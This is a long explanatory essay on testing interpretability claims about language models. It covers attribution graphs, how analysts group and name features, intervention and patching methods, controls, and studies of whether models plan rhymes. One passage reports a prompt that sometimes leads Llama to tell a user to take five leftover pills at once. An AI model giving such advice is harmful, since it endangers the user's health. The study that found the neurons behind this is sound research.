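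*How Do Linear Probes Emerge* (2026) looked for recurring features in graphs from 100 prompts. These graphs explain the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from a model's activations, rather than the model's next token. The less important parts of the graphs varied, but the features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This is evidence that the graphs share a core set of features, but a random feature is rarely active, so even a feature that appears 21 times as often may be absent on most prompts.

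The result closest to the Dallas claim comes from *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), which had a language model group the features in graphs for 100 questions about capitals. The language model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of the graphs, so the step seems to be represented consistently. This doesn't show that the answers depended on the step, because a model may represent Texas whenever it reads "Dallas", whatever the question.

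Other methods search for one circuit over a whole dataset, but the circuit they find still depends on the dataset chosen. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on variants of the same task. On average, two variants shared between 30% and 66% of their combined top edges, depending on the task, the model and what varied. In one case, a circuit found on one variant had a faithfulness score of 39% on a second variant, compared with 93% for the circuit found on the second variant.

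Circuits for entirely different tasks can also overlap heavily. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) found that with one method, the overlap was usually 36% to 80%. Some parts of a model are probably useful for almost any text, so finding them in a graph is little evidence of how the model does a particular task. With another method, the overlap was about 38% or less, so the result also depends on the method.

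*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides baselines for interpreting such numbers. On one task in which Qwen 2.5 7B rates text, the circuits for the original and reworded instructions shared 75% of their combined edges. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared only 65 to 70%, so the rewording made no more difference than a new sample of examples. Across the study, circuits for different rating tasks shared 24 to 49%, and random sets of edges shared at most 5%. Renaming the prompt's field labels reduced the overlap by 10 to 25 percentage points more than rewording the instruction did.

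The sender of the Dallas link could make a similar comparison between two sets of graphs. Prompts in the first set would name many different cities and ask, in several wordings, for the capital of the state each city is in. Prompts in the second set would mention the same cities but ask for something that doesn't depend on the state, such as the country. If the path from state features to the answer appears throughout the first set and is rare in the second, the general claim becomes much more plausible. If the state features are equally influential in both sets, they may accompany any mention of an American city.

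## Grouping and naming features

The sender, not the software, created the group called "Texas" in the Dallas graph by picking six nodes, combining them and typing a name. Most circuit diagrams in papers are made the same way, by a person who reduces a pruned graph, which can have hundreds of nodes, to a handful of labelled boxes and arrows. Researchers call these boxes supernodes, and each one stands for a set of features that the analyst treats as a single step.

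### From a pruned graph to a diagram

An analyst often starts at the output and works backward, opening the strongest inputs to each node and reading their feature pages. According to the user notes *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, Ctrl-clicking a node in circuit-tracer's viewer pins it to the subgraph. Holding G while clicking several nodes groups them, and clicking the text below a group renames it. Reading the feature pages takes longer than these steps, and Patel and colleagues, citing Anthropic, estimate that the work takes one to two hours per graph.

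Neuronpedia describes the subgraph as something users build from their hypotheses about the model's reasoning. This is a sensible way to search a large graph, but someone who expects a Texas step will look for Texas features and pin those. The finished diagram is therefore weak evidence that no other route matters.

The arrows also depend on the grouping. To draw an arrow from one group to another, Ameisen and colleagues take a weighted average over the nodes n in the target group:

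edge = Σ e_n c_n / Σ e_n

Here c_n is the share of the node's input that comes from the source group, and e_n is the share that comes from outside the node's own group. Suppose a "Texas" group has two nodes. One gets half its input from the "Dallas" group and none from its partner, so c = 0.5 and e = 1. The other gets 20% from "Dallas", 60% from its partner and 20% from elsewhere, so c = 0.2 and e = 0.4. The weight of the arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" is (0.5 + 0.08) / 1.4 ≈ 0.41. Weighting by e_n reduces the effect of nodes that get most of their input from their own group. If the analyst left the second node out of the diagram, the arrow's weight would rise to 0.5, even though the model was unchanged.

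### Why single features are too narrow

Analysts group features rather than drawing one box per feature because features are often more specific than the step they want to describe. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". The features also became less general as the transcoder got larger. A smaller transcoder might have broader features, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

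A general feature can also have gaps. Researchers have found that more specific features sometimes take over some of its cases, leaving something like a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". A general Texas feature could likewise stay inactive on "Dallas" because a narrower feature already covers that city. Someone who looked only for the general feature would then wrongly conclude that the model had not represented Texas.

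Grouping avoids both problems. In the acronym prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features are active on "Digital", each for different capitalizations and contexts of the word. The researchers put them in one box because these differences don't affect the acronym, which uses only the initial D, and because all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes.

The researchers had no fixed rule for grouping features. Depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate, they grouped features that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar tokens, or had similar incoming and outgoing edges. They generally wanted the features in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, by output direction or by their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they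 needed.

### What a box can hide

The features in a group need only one relevant aspect in common and can otherwise be quite different. The "Michael Jordan" box in Anthropic's diagram of the basketball prompt includes features for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and polysemantic features, including the one that is more active on "synergy" than on Jordan's name. Including that feature is reasonable if the claim is only that the features in the box carried information about Jordan on this prompt. It would be a mistake to treat the box as the model's concept of Michael Jordan, or to expect the same features to represent him on other prompts.

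Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their feature descriptions are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when the features are active. They suspect that groups with names like "harmful request" or "unknown entity" combine features with specialized roles at different depths of the model. If so, one group may hide several steps of the computation.

The diagrams also leave out necessary but "boring" features, so the researchers didn't measure whether the diagrams are sufficient to explain the output. They didn't measure how coherent their groups are either, and left readers to judge that. They suggest that future work could compare a family of similar prompts and set aside the features that are active on all of them. That would at least replace the analyst's sense of what is boring with a rule, but a feature active on every prompt could still be essential to the mechanism.

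Readers can reasonably treat such a diagram as a proposal about part of the computation, but the boxes alone might not produce the answer.

### One graph, two stories

Two people can follow the same criteria and still reach different conclusions. Here is an invented example, with three features at "Dallas" that lead to features for saying "Austin":

| Feature | Active on | Direct contribution to "say Austin" |
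|---|---|---|
| A | The word "Dallas" | 0 |
| B | Names of cities in Texas | 0.5 |
| C | "Texas" and Texan institutions | 0.2 |

Suppose feature A activates feature B, which activates feature C. One analyst groups B with C and calls the group "Texas". Their diagram shows Dallas → Texas → Austin, with the whole contribution of 0.7 coming from the "Texas" box, so the model appears to work out the state first and then its capital.

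Another analyst groups A with B and calls the group "Texas cities". In their diagram, 0.5 comes from "Texas cities" and only 0.2 from "Texas", so the model now appears to rely mostly on an association between cities that often occur together.

In both versions, the members of each group promote one another and have no opposing effects. The analysts disagree only about feature B, which both have described correctly. They could partly resolve this by testing whether B is active on "the Lone Star State" in a text that names no city. If it is, the first grouping becomes more plausible.

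Similar differences occur with real graphs. Patel and colleagues had a language model regroup graphs that people had already annotated. For a prompt about the season after spring, the language model made a group called "say summer", while the human annotators made a broader group for seasons and times of year, so only the automatic diagram shows the specific answer as a separate step. For "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", the language model separated countries, nationalities and languages, which the human annotators had combined into broader groups.

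No published study seems to have given several people the same attribution graph and measured how well their groupings agree. The closest studies concern single features or components. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently judged interpretations of 40 features. For 92.5% of the features, they agreed on whether the interpretation was plausible (kappa 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When they chose a relation label, agreement fell to 70% and kappa to 0.58. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also measured agreement, but its annotators rated finished descriptions of circuit components.

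Analysts can disagree more about grouping than about either of the other tasks, because they decide which nodes to include, how many groups to make and where to divide them. A simple study could count how often two people agree on whether a pair of features belongs together. In the invented example, the analysts agree on only one of the three pairs, since both keep A and C apart.

### Letting a language model do it

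Three projects from 2025 and 2026 automate the grouping, each using different evidence about the features.

Patel and colleagues use GPT-5 mini to group features by their written descriptions. The model writes each description from five of the feature's top-activating examples and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and makes a final pass to merge, rename or drop groups. Patel and colleagues instruct it to separate features that represent a concept from features that promote saying it, to prefer specific names, and to leave out most grammatical features. Processing costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

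The pipeline ignores each feature's layer and position and all the edges between features. It can therefore group two features because their descriptions are similar, even if they do different things on the prompt.

The researchers compared its groups with those in 15 human-annotated graphs for Gemma 2 2B. A language model wrote a description of each group. It then had to pick out the group's feature from ten feature descriptions and, in a separate test, identify which five of ten texts activated features in the group.

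| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Finding the feature | Finding the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 | 6.6 | 67% | 82% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 27 | 7.1 | 81% | 82% |
| Automatic, all features | 208 | 8.3 | 93% | 83% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22% | 55% |
| Guessing | – | – | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups did much better on the feature test, but that test favors them because the pipeline grouped features by their descriptions and the test measures whether the descriptions match. A human analyst might group features by their edges or a shared role, like the "Digital" features that matter only because the word starts with D. Such a group could be right for the prompt and still score badly.

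The test also draws wrong answer choices from ungrouped features. If a person groups only 34 features, the ungrouped ones probably include others about the same concepts, which makes the test harder. When the pipeline sorts every feature, the ones left ungrouped are mostly irrelevant and easy to rule out. This may be why the pipeline's score rose from 82% with the top 200 features to 93% with all of them. On the text test, people and the pipeline scored about the same.

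The pipeline was very good at finding a step that the researchers already expected. It missed the intermediate step in only three of the 100 graphs about capitals, half of which were for US states and half for countries. In two of those, the relevant features were in the graph but the pipeline didn't group them, and in the third the pruned graph had none. Switching off the groups it did find made the right answer less likely, so they were not just a by-product of reading the city's name.

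Finding something unexpected is harder. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate the graphs on five criteria, such as whether they contained a hidden intermediate concept. They used the ratings to choose ten graphs to review by hand, and found two interesting. Nobody reviewed the other 990, so it is unknown how many of those were interesting.

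One of the two was for "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to name the Flathead River. The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. But a highway that follows "the North" something quite likely follows a river, so the features could also reflect what the model had inferred from the sentence so far. The graph is a good reason to run an experiment, which is how Patel and colleagues intend people to use such graphs.

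### Grouping by behavior

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they respond to a few new prompts. For the Dallas question, a language model writes roughly five short sentences on related concepts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software measures each feature's activation on every sentence, then uses fixed rules to assign the feature a role and a name. For example, if a feature's highest activation always falls on "Texas", the software names it "Texas". If a feature in layer 7 or later peaks on words like "is" or "the" just before a particular word, the software names it "Say" plus that word.

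Checking a feature on several sentences can correct a label that looks right on one prompt. One feature peaks on "is" in the Dallas question, so an analyst might take it for a feature about that word. On the other sentences, it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", but always shortly before "capital", so its label under the rules is "Say (capital)".

When rules assign features to groups, anyone can check why a feature ended up in its group, which isn't possible when a language model makes the decision. But the rules still depend on the researchers' choices. Birardi and Paulo use four roles, which they describe as a deliberate simplification, while three standard clustering methods applied to the same measurements favored 8, 10 and 13 clusters. The rules also rely on a list of English function words, and the rules failed on a French prompt until the researchers added French ones.

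A successful test may reveal little about the grouping, as their comparison with the human-annotated Dallas graph shows. They took prompts about the other 49 states, weakened the features for each state and its capital, and strengthened features from the Dallas graph to see whether the model would answer "Austin". This worked for 40 states with the automatic groups, 38 with the human ones, and at most six with the most influential features regardless of concept. The automatic and human groups gave similar results even though the automatic version has more than twenty times as many features.

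Both groupings clearly contain features that can push the model toward "Austin". But Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each state, at several strengths, and counted a success if any attempt worked. One combination strengthened only the features for the capital itself, so a success may not have involved the "Texas" group.

When the names of the human groups were shuffled, the method chose the wrong features to strengthen and never succeeded. This suggests the names carry information, although the features it chose with shuffled names also had less influence on the output to begin with.

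### Grouping by cause and effect

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from what each component does in the graph. They use MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, though their method would also work with features. For each neuron, they calculate how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. They call these two lists the neuron's attribution profile.

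Top examples and promoted tokens can miss much of this information. In a separate test, the eight tokens before the active one explained neurons well only in the first three layers. An analyst who reads a short snippet around the peak activation may miss the word that caused it.

To decide whether two neurons belong together, Arora and colleagues compare their inputs and their outputs separately, using cosine similarity. They set negative similarities to zero and combine the two numbers, a and b, with a harmonic mean:

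s = 2ab / (a + b)

If two neurons have very similar inputs (a = 0.9) but different effects (b = 0.1), s is only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If their effects are opposite, s is zero. This keeps a neuron that promotes "Austin" apart from one that suppresses it, even if both respond to "Dallas". The researchers average s over all the prompts where both neurons appear, then run a clustering algorithm on the results.

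Researchers still have to choose the number of groups by hand. With 64 groups for the questions about capitals, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects, compared with about 10% for a standard clustering method. But the silhouette score, which measures how clearly groups are separated and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16. Many neurons must therefore lie near a boundary, where a small change in method could move them to another group.

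One of the 64 groups was named "Dallas Texas". Switching it off lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, so the group does affect the answer. But an earlier manual analysis of the same circuit had separate groups for "Dallas" and "Texas". If the city and the state share a group, the diagram can't show a step from one to the other, which is what the sender of the Dallas link wants to demonstrate.

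Arora and colleagues also compared human and automatic descriptions of eight human-made groups. A language model predicted each group's inputs and effects from a description, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. Human and automatic descriptions scored about the same for inputs (0.78 and 0.77), but the automatic ones did better for effects (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison wasn't quite even, since the automatic descriptions' scores were for the best of 20 attempts and the human descriptions came from one expert.

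### Coherent groups and correct ones

All these scores measure whether a group's members resemble one another or fit the group's description. A group can score well on both without corresponding to a step in the model's computation.

Patel and colleagues showed this with their own pipeline. They ran it on about 200 addition problems and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 groups. About 65% of the names referred to something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or a plus sign, and 29% were about producing a number. Only 12 names referred to any mechanism of arithmetic. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. A group of features for plus signs is coherent, but it doesn't explain how the model adds.

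Part of the problem arises before grouping, when the pipeline describes each feature from only five dataset examples. Dataset examples misled even Ameisen and colleagues about the 6 + 9 feature. If the pipeline describes such a feature as "numbers" or "sums ending in 5", grouping cannot recover the missing step. The detailed evidence for this mechanism comes from Anthropic's models, and Gemma 2 2B may add differently, which could also explain some of the failure.

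A group's label can be misleading even when the group affects the model's output. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to tell a user to take five leftover pills at once. Switching off one group of 51 neurons reduced the share of harmful answers from 28% to zero. The group's automatic label was "urgent medication reminders", but the researchers think the group is responsible for following instructions in general. Someone who read only the label and the result would probably misunderstand why the model gave dangerous advice.

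Human reviewers don't reliably catch such mistakes if they see the automatic label first. In *DECODE* (2026), experts checked feature labels using clusters of machine-written explanations. One expert read the clusters before the examples, and the clusters influenced that expert's interpretation.

The same study describes an error that can't be seen by looking at a single feature page. One feature was active on "state", and another was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". The label "references to 'state'" was accurate for the first feature, but the boundary between the two features was arbitrary, which was clear only when they were compared.

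The recipient of the Dallas link can make similar comparisons. The "Texas" group has only six nodes, so the recipient can read their pages side by side in a few minutes, ideally with those of a few influential nodes at "Dallas" that the sender left out. The recipient can then remove any feature that might stand for Dallas or for cities in general and see how much of the group's contribution to "Austin" remains. It also helps to ask a colleague to group the same nodes without seeing the sender's names. If the colleague groups most of the "Texas" features with "Dallas", the sender needs other evidence that the model identifies the state as a separate step.

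## Testing a proposed circuit by intervention

The groups of Dallas features come from a graph of the local replacement model, so even if they are carefully chosen, the original model could reach "Austin" by other steps. To test this, a researcher changes the features while the original model is running.

The hypothesis for the Dallas prompt is the chain Dallas → Texas → capital → Austin. If it is correct, replacing the Texas features with those of another state should produce that state's capital, and blocking the capital step should leave the model with only the state. The main rival explanation is that Gemma associates Dallas directly with Austin, and that the Texas features are active only because the prompt mentions a Texan city. In that case, changing the Texas features should have little effect on the answer.

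### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tested this chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Hanna and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and colleagues first made a graph for the same question about Oakland and found a group of California features in it. They then reran the Dallas prompt, multiplying the Texas features at "Dallas" by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original values, presumably those from the Oakland prompt. They made these changes in layers 16 to 21 of the model's 26.

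| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | at most 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | at most 3.6% | 11.2% |
| not | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| the | 5.3% | 4.1% |

"Sacramento" became the most likely answer, as the hypothesis predicts. A higher probability for "Sacramento" leaves less for all other tokens, but "Austin" fell by more than this explains. "Austin" was almost six times as likely as "not" before the change and only slightly more likely than "not" afterward. The rise of "San" suggests that the California features also promote other places in California, such as San Francisco and San Diego.

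However, the swap makes two changes at once. Very strong California features might produce "Sacramento" even if Gemma had never used the Texas features to answer the original question. Suppressing only the Texas features tests this rival explanation better, and Lin did this on Neuronpedia in August 2025. The answer changed to "Albany", the capital of New York. Suppressing the "capital" group instead gave "Texas", and adding a California feature gave "Sacramento".

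The first two results fit the chain well. With Texas suppressed, the model still named a state capital, and it named the right state when the capital step was removed. Lin calls the results "pretty strong evidence" but not proof. The hypothesis doesn't predict New York in particular, so the suppression may have done more than remove Texas.

Researchers can also let the model keep writing after they change its features. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma the start of a Spanish sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays, which it normally continues with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed while the subject stayed the same, which is a more specific result than a drop in the probability of one word.

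### Constrained, iterative and direct-effects patching

Patching means replacing activations during a run. It is fairly simple for a per-layer feature, but a cross-layer feature contributes to several layers, and adding its contributions one after another can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 1.0 to layer 2 and 1.0 to layer 3, but in the original model, 0.6 of the amount in layer 3 is a response to layer 2. Adding 1.0 at layer 2 already makes layer 3 produce 0.6, so adding the feature's full 1.0 there brings the total to 1.6 instead of 1.0.

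Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the changed MLP outputs for it in advance, hold the outputs at those values, and let the model run normally after the range ends. Features within the range can't respond to the change, so the result depends on where the range stops. In the acronym prompt, for example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layers 13 and above. The researchers therefore expected suppressing "Analytics" to have less effect if the range extended far past layer 13, because the patch would hold more of those features fixed.

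The same issue affects the Dallas test, which also used constrained patching. Hanna and colleagues chose layers 16 to 21 because that range is late enough for all the changed features to have an effect. But in the graph they link to, the four features grouped as "capital cities / say a capital city" are in layers 7 to 21. A constrained patch that ends at layer 21 would prevent all four from responding to the loss of Texas. The result is therefore evidence that the answer depends on the state features, but it doesn't test whether they work through that group. (The match is uncertain, because the paper describes a cross-layer set of features while the linked graph appears to use the per-layer one.)

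Iterative patching recalculates the features at each layer in the range, so a change to the Texas feature could alter a capital feature and, through it, later features. It is the default in circuit-tracer. Errors build up because the activations pass through the transcoders repeatedly. If the expected effect doesn't appear, the cause may be these errors rather than a mistake in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a particular edge because fewer things change at once.

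Circuit-tracer also offers direct-effects patching, which freezes the other features so that a change can act only directly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports an intervention on Qwen models with and without this freezing. After "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen 3 14B writes "an", apparently because it is about to write "accountant". When Qwen models wrongly chose "a", multiplying the features for the coming noun by five made "an" much more likely. With the other features frozen, the same change hurt as often as it helped. The "accountant" features therefore seem to depend on intermediate features for producing "a" or "an", which the first experiment alone could not have established.

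Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention patterns fixed during their tests. This is a fair way to test the graph's edges, which they calculated with those patterns, but it excludes any effect that a change would have on where the model attends. A test of what the model would do without a feature, such as whether it would still refuse a request, should let attention change. Running the test both ways is better. If the effect is large with fixed attention but disappears when attention can change, the model may be compensating by attending to something else.

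Fixed attention also makes some predictions almost certain to succeed. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. The edge from A to B comes from fixed weights that the original model shares, so suppressing A will nearly always reduce B. Changes in C and the word are more informative. When researchers suppress the Texas feature, a drop in the features it directly activates is therefore much weaker evidence than a change in the answer.

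### How hard to push

Feature activations are never negative, so a multiplier of −4 produces a value that never occurs in normal use. If a Texas feature has an activation of 5, switching it off lowers the activation by 5, while multiplying it by −4 lowers it by 25.

Ameisen and colleagues often need to set features to negative values to change the output meaningfully, and when they add an inactive feature, they often set it well above its usual range. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism and that larger changes compensate for the missing part. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the "say _A" group had only a minor effect, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear one. That group contains one feature, while the "say D_" group contains six.

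This explanation is reasonable, but a very large push can also move the activations to a region where later layers behave unpredictably. The change in output might then have little to do with what the feature normally does. It helps to report results at several strengths, including zero. If "Austin" became steadily less likely as the Texas features fell from their normal values to zero, that would be better evidence than a sudden change at −4.

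### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also switched off features one at a time to measure the effect on later features, again using 20 prompts. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the size of its effect was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and a value of 1 means they are identical. Few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or the reverse.

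Graph influence is therefore a good guide to which effects will be large. But influence has no sign, so the correlation doesn't measure whether graphs correctly predict increases and decreases. The researchers also held the patch over only three layers, starting at the feature's own, a choice they call arbitrary.

A stricter test compares the local replacement model with the original as a whole. The researchers made the same change in both models and compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. One layer after the intervention, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. With a similarity of 0.8, even a predicted change of the best possible size would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this layer seems to come from the direction of the change rather than its size.

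The discrepancies then grow from layer to layer. Predicted directions gradually become less accurate, and predicted sizes can be completely wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalization divisors are responsible, because recalculating them can keep activations from growing too much. Per-layer transcoders had similar errors in direction.

A prediction about a feature two layers away therefore deserves more confidence than one about how an early feature affects the output. In the sender's graph, the earliest Texas feature is in layer 4, more than twenty layers before the answer. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only at a "very coarse level".

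### Why positive results can mislead

Ameisen and colleagues usually confirmed the effects they expected in their case studies, but they point out several ways their tests were lenient. For example, they typically changed a whole group of features at once. If suppressing six Texas features removes "Austin", one of the six may account for the whole effect, and the other five may not belong in the group.

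They also tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. If an irrelevant group of features has a 5% chance of producing the expected answer at any one setting, the chance that it does so in at least one of 20 independent settings is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real figure would be lower because neighboring layers give similar results, but a single success after a long search is still weak evidence.

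Finally, they mostly checked only whether an effect went in the predicted direction. This test is easy to pass if the prediction is that the right answer will become less likely, because almost any serious damage to the model has that effect. A prediction that "Sacramento" will become the top answer is much harder to satisfy by accident.

Even a precise and convincing result can be a coincidence. For "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that calculates the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The model could have lost the 6 and added 9 to itself, giving 18 and a final digit of 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should make it add 6 to itself and answer 92, but it answered 91.

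The results still support the broader claim about separate paths. In both cases the tens digit stayed the same and the last digit changed. Suppressing the last-digit features also left the features for the sum's approximate size mostly intact, and suppressing the size features did not affect the last-digit path. The more detailed explanation of how the model arrived at 98 failed, and the researchers learned this only because they tried the other digit.

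### Controls

The most important control is to make an equally large change to unrelated features. In the Dallas example, these should come from the same token and layers as the Texas group. The tester should adjust the multipliers until the total change to the activations is the same size, rather than simply multiply six random features by −4, because a fixed multiplier changes a weakly active feature much less than a strong one. If random features also turn "Austin" into "Albany", Lin's result is not evidence for a Texas step. Birardi and Paulo use a similar control, comparing state features with other features of equal total influence.

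*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that, in its experiments on "a" and "an", switching off random features that were active at the last word sometimes made the model perform worse, but strengthening random features did not make it perform better. Where possible, testers should therefore look for an intervention that corrects a wrong answer, since random changes are more likely to damage a model than to improve it.

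Running the same intervention on other prompts provides another check. Suppressing Texas features should not change the model's answer when it is asked for the capital of France or the country Dallas is in. If it does, the intervention is probably too strong. But it should change the answer when Houston replaces Dallas in the original prompt, provided the same features are active there.

It also helps to write down the predictions, the layers, the strengths and what would count as a failure before running the test. A tester could choose the settings using ten states, then apply them unchanged to the other 39 (excluding Texas) and report how many gave the right capital. This prevents the tester from choosing the best setting for each state afterward. Writing down predictions also guards against explanations like the one for 98, because anyone who had written down 92 as the next prediction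 would have known immediately that something was wrong.

### Do language models plan their rhymes?

Researchers have followed up the original Haiku study's claim about rhyming much more thoroughly than its Dallas claim. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before Haiku began the second. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added features for "green", it ended the line with that word, although "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

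The change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" matters as much as the new rhyme, because a model that picked its rhyme at the last moment would have no reason to change the middle of the line. Later studies distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation affects a later word, from backward planning, in which the model uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to it. But *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original evidence was a handful of persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't examine.

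Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To count as planning, a feature had to directly promote a specific future word, and suppressing it early had to remove that word and change both the next word and at least one word in between. They did not count cases where suppression produced nonsense or the future word was already in the prompt. No feature met both criteria. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only just before that word, so Gemma seemed to be improvising.

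The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires a "1" near the end of the line. Suppressing features for that "1" made the model close the bracket early and fail the test. But the first criterion is strict, and a feature for a rhyming sound rather than a particular word might not meet it, even if the model used that sound to shape the whole line.

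Maar and colleagues looked for plans of that kind in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered with average activations rather than features, taking the average at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracting the average for another, and adding 1.5 times the difference at a single token. In almost all the models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the models rhymed without steering. Steering Gemma 2 9B toward "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

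To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. If the rest of the second line had been written to lead up to the rhyme, the model should tend to produce that rhyme again without seeing the first line. Every model did so more often than chance, and about as often for lines written under steering as for ordinary ones. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

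Their regeneration test is better evidence of planning than the change of rhyme. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, but that word determines what the second line must rhyme with, so steering there would change the rhyme even in a model that didn't plan ahead. They also selected the layer and position with the largest effect, though they then measured results over 1,000 couplets for each pair of rhymes.

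*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used transcoder features and a stricter test of backward planning. In Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, the researchers multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7, values they had found by manual search. This showed forward planning in the larger models, which then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%.

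The researchers then tested whether the steered lines led into the new rhyme better than the original lines did. They gave the model either the original line or the steered one, without its last word, and steered it toward the new rhyme in both cases. The model produced that rhyme about equally often, so the steered lines did not lead into it noticeably better. This doesn't contradict the result from Maar and colleagues, because a line can make its rhyme more likely than chance without leading into it better than a line written for a different rhyme. The Qwen study did find a few features that the model seemed to use to plan short phrases such as "in the night".

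In *Where's the Plan?*, the most recent and best controlled of these studies, Ma and Rui (2026) tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes trained on activations at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well for the largest model in each family. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a line that ended in a different rhyme. Only Gemma 3 27B regularly switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of completions at the best layer. The other models still depended on the last word of the first line, even when their activations at the line break contained information about the rhyme.

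Ma and Rui checked that replacing activations didn't produce new rhymes by itself. Replacing the last word's activations with zeros, or with activations from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the target rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, patching five attention heads along the path from the last word to the line break gave the new rhyme in 57% of completions, while random sets of heads never did. They used only five pairs of prompts and calculated margins of error from the variation between pairs, so the margin around the 63% figure is wide, from 48% to 78%. Their experiments show where the models keep information about the rhyme, but don't test whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it.

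Many models carry information about a rhyme forward, and there is some evidence that it shapes the words leading up to the rhyme, but the size of this effect depends on the model and the test. The claim that language models plan their rhymes is therefore too broad, though the Haiku examples are still good evidence that Haiku planned those particular lines.

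## Repeating the analysis with other features, models and software

The Dallas claim would be more convincing if someone else could repeat the sender's result. There are four ways to do this, and they catch different mistakes.

The easiest check is to reopen the link to the attribution graph. Reopening it shows the same saved file, so this can only reveal mistakes in how the sender described the graph, such as leaving an influential node out of the diagram.

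A recipient can also regenerate the graph with the same prompt, model and transcoders. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, this takes seconds for the smallest Qwen 3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. A fresh graph can expose a corrupted upload, a setting the sender didn't report, or a bug the developers have since fixed. Using different software is a better check for bugs, because rerunning the same code would reproduce them. But if the transcoders describe the model badly, the new graph will too.

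Repeating the analysis with a different set of features shows whether the result depends on one set of transcoders. But standard graphs all freeze attention and add error terms, so graphs built from different features could still be wrong in the same way. The most independent check uses neither transcoders nor attribution. For example, some of the rhyming studies used probes and average activations to test a claim from Anthropic's graphs.

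### Cross-layer and per-layer graphs

For Gemma 2 2B, the easiest way to change the features is to switch between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on Neuronpedia, which can give quite different results. For an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report that the average path from prompt to output was 2.3 steps long with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. On another prompt, the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37, but the completeness scores were almost the same (0.80 and 0.78).

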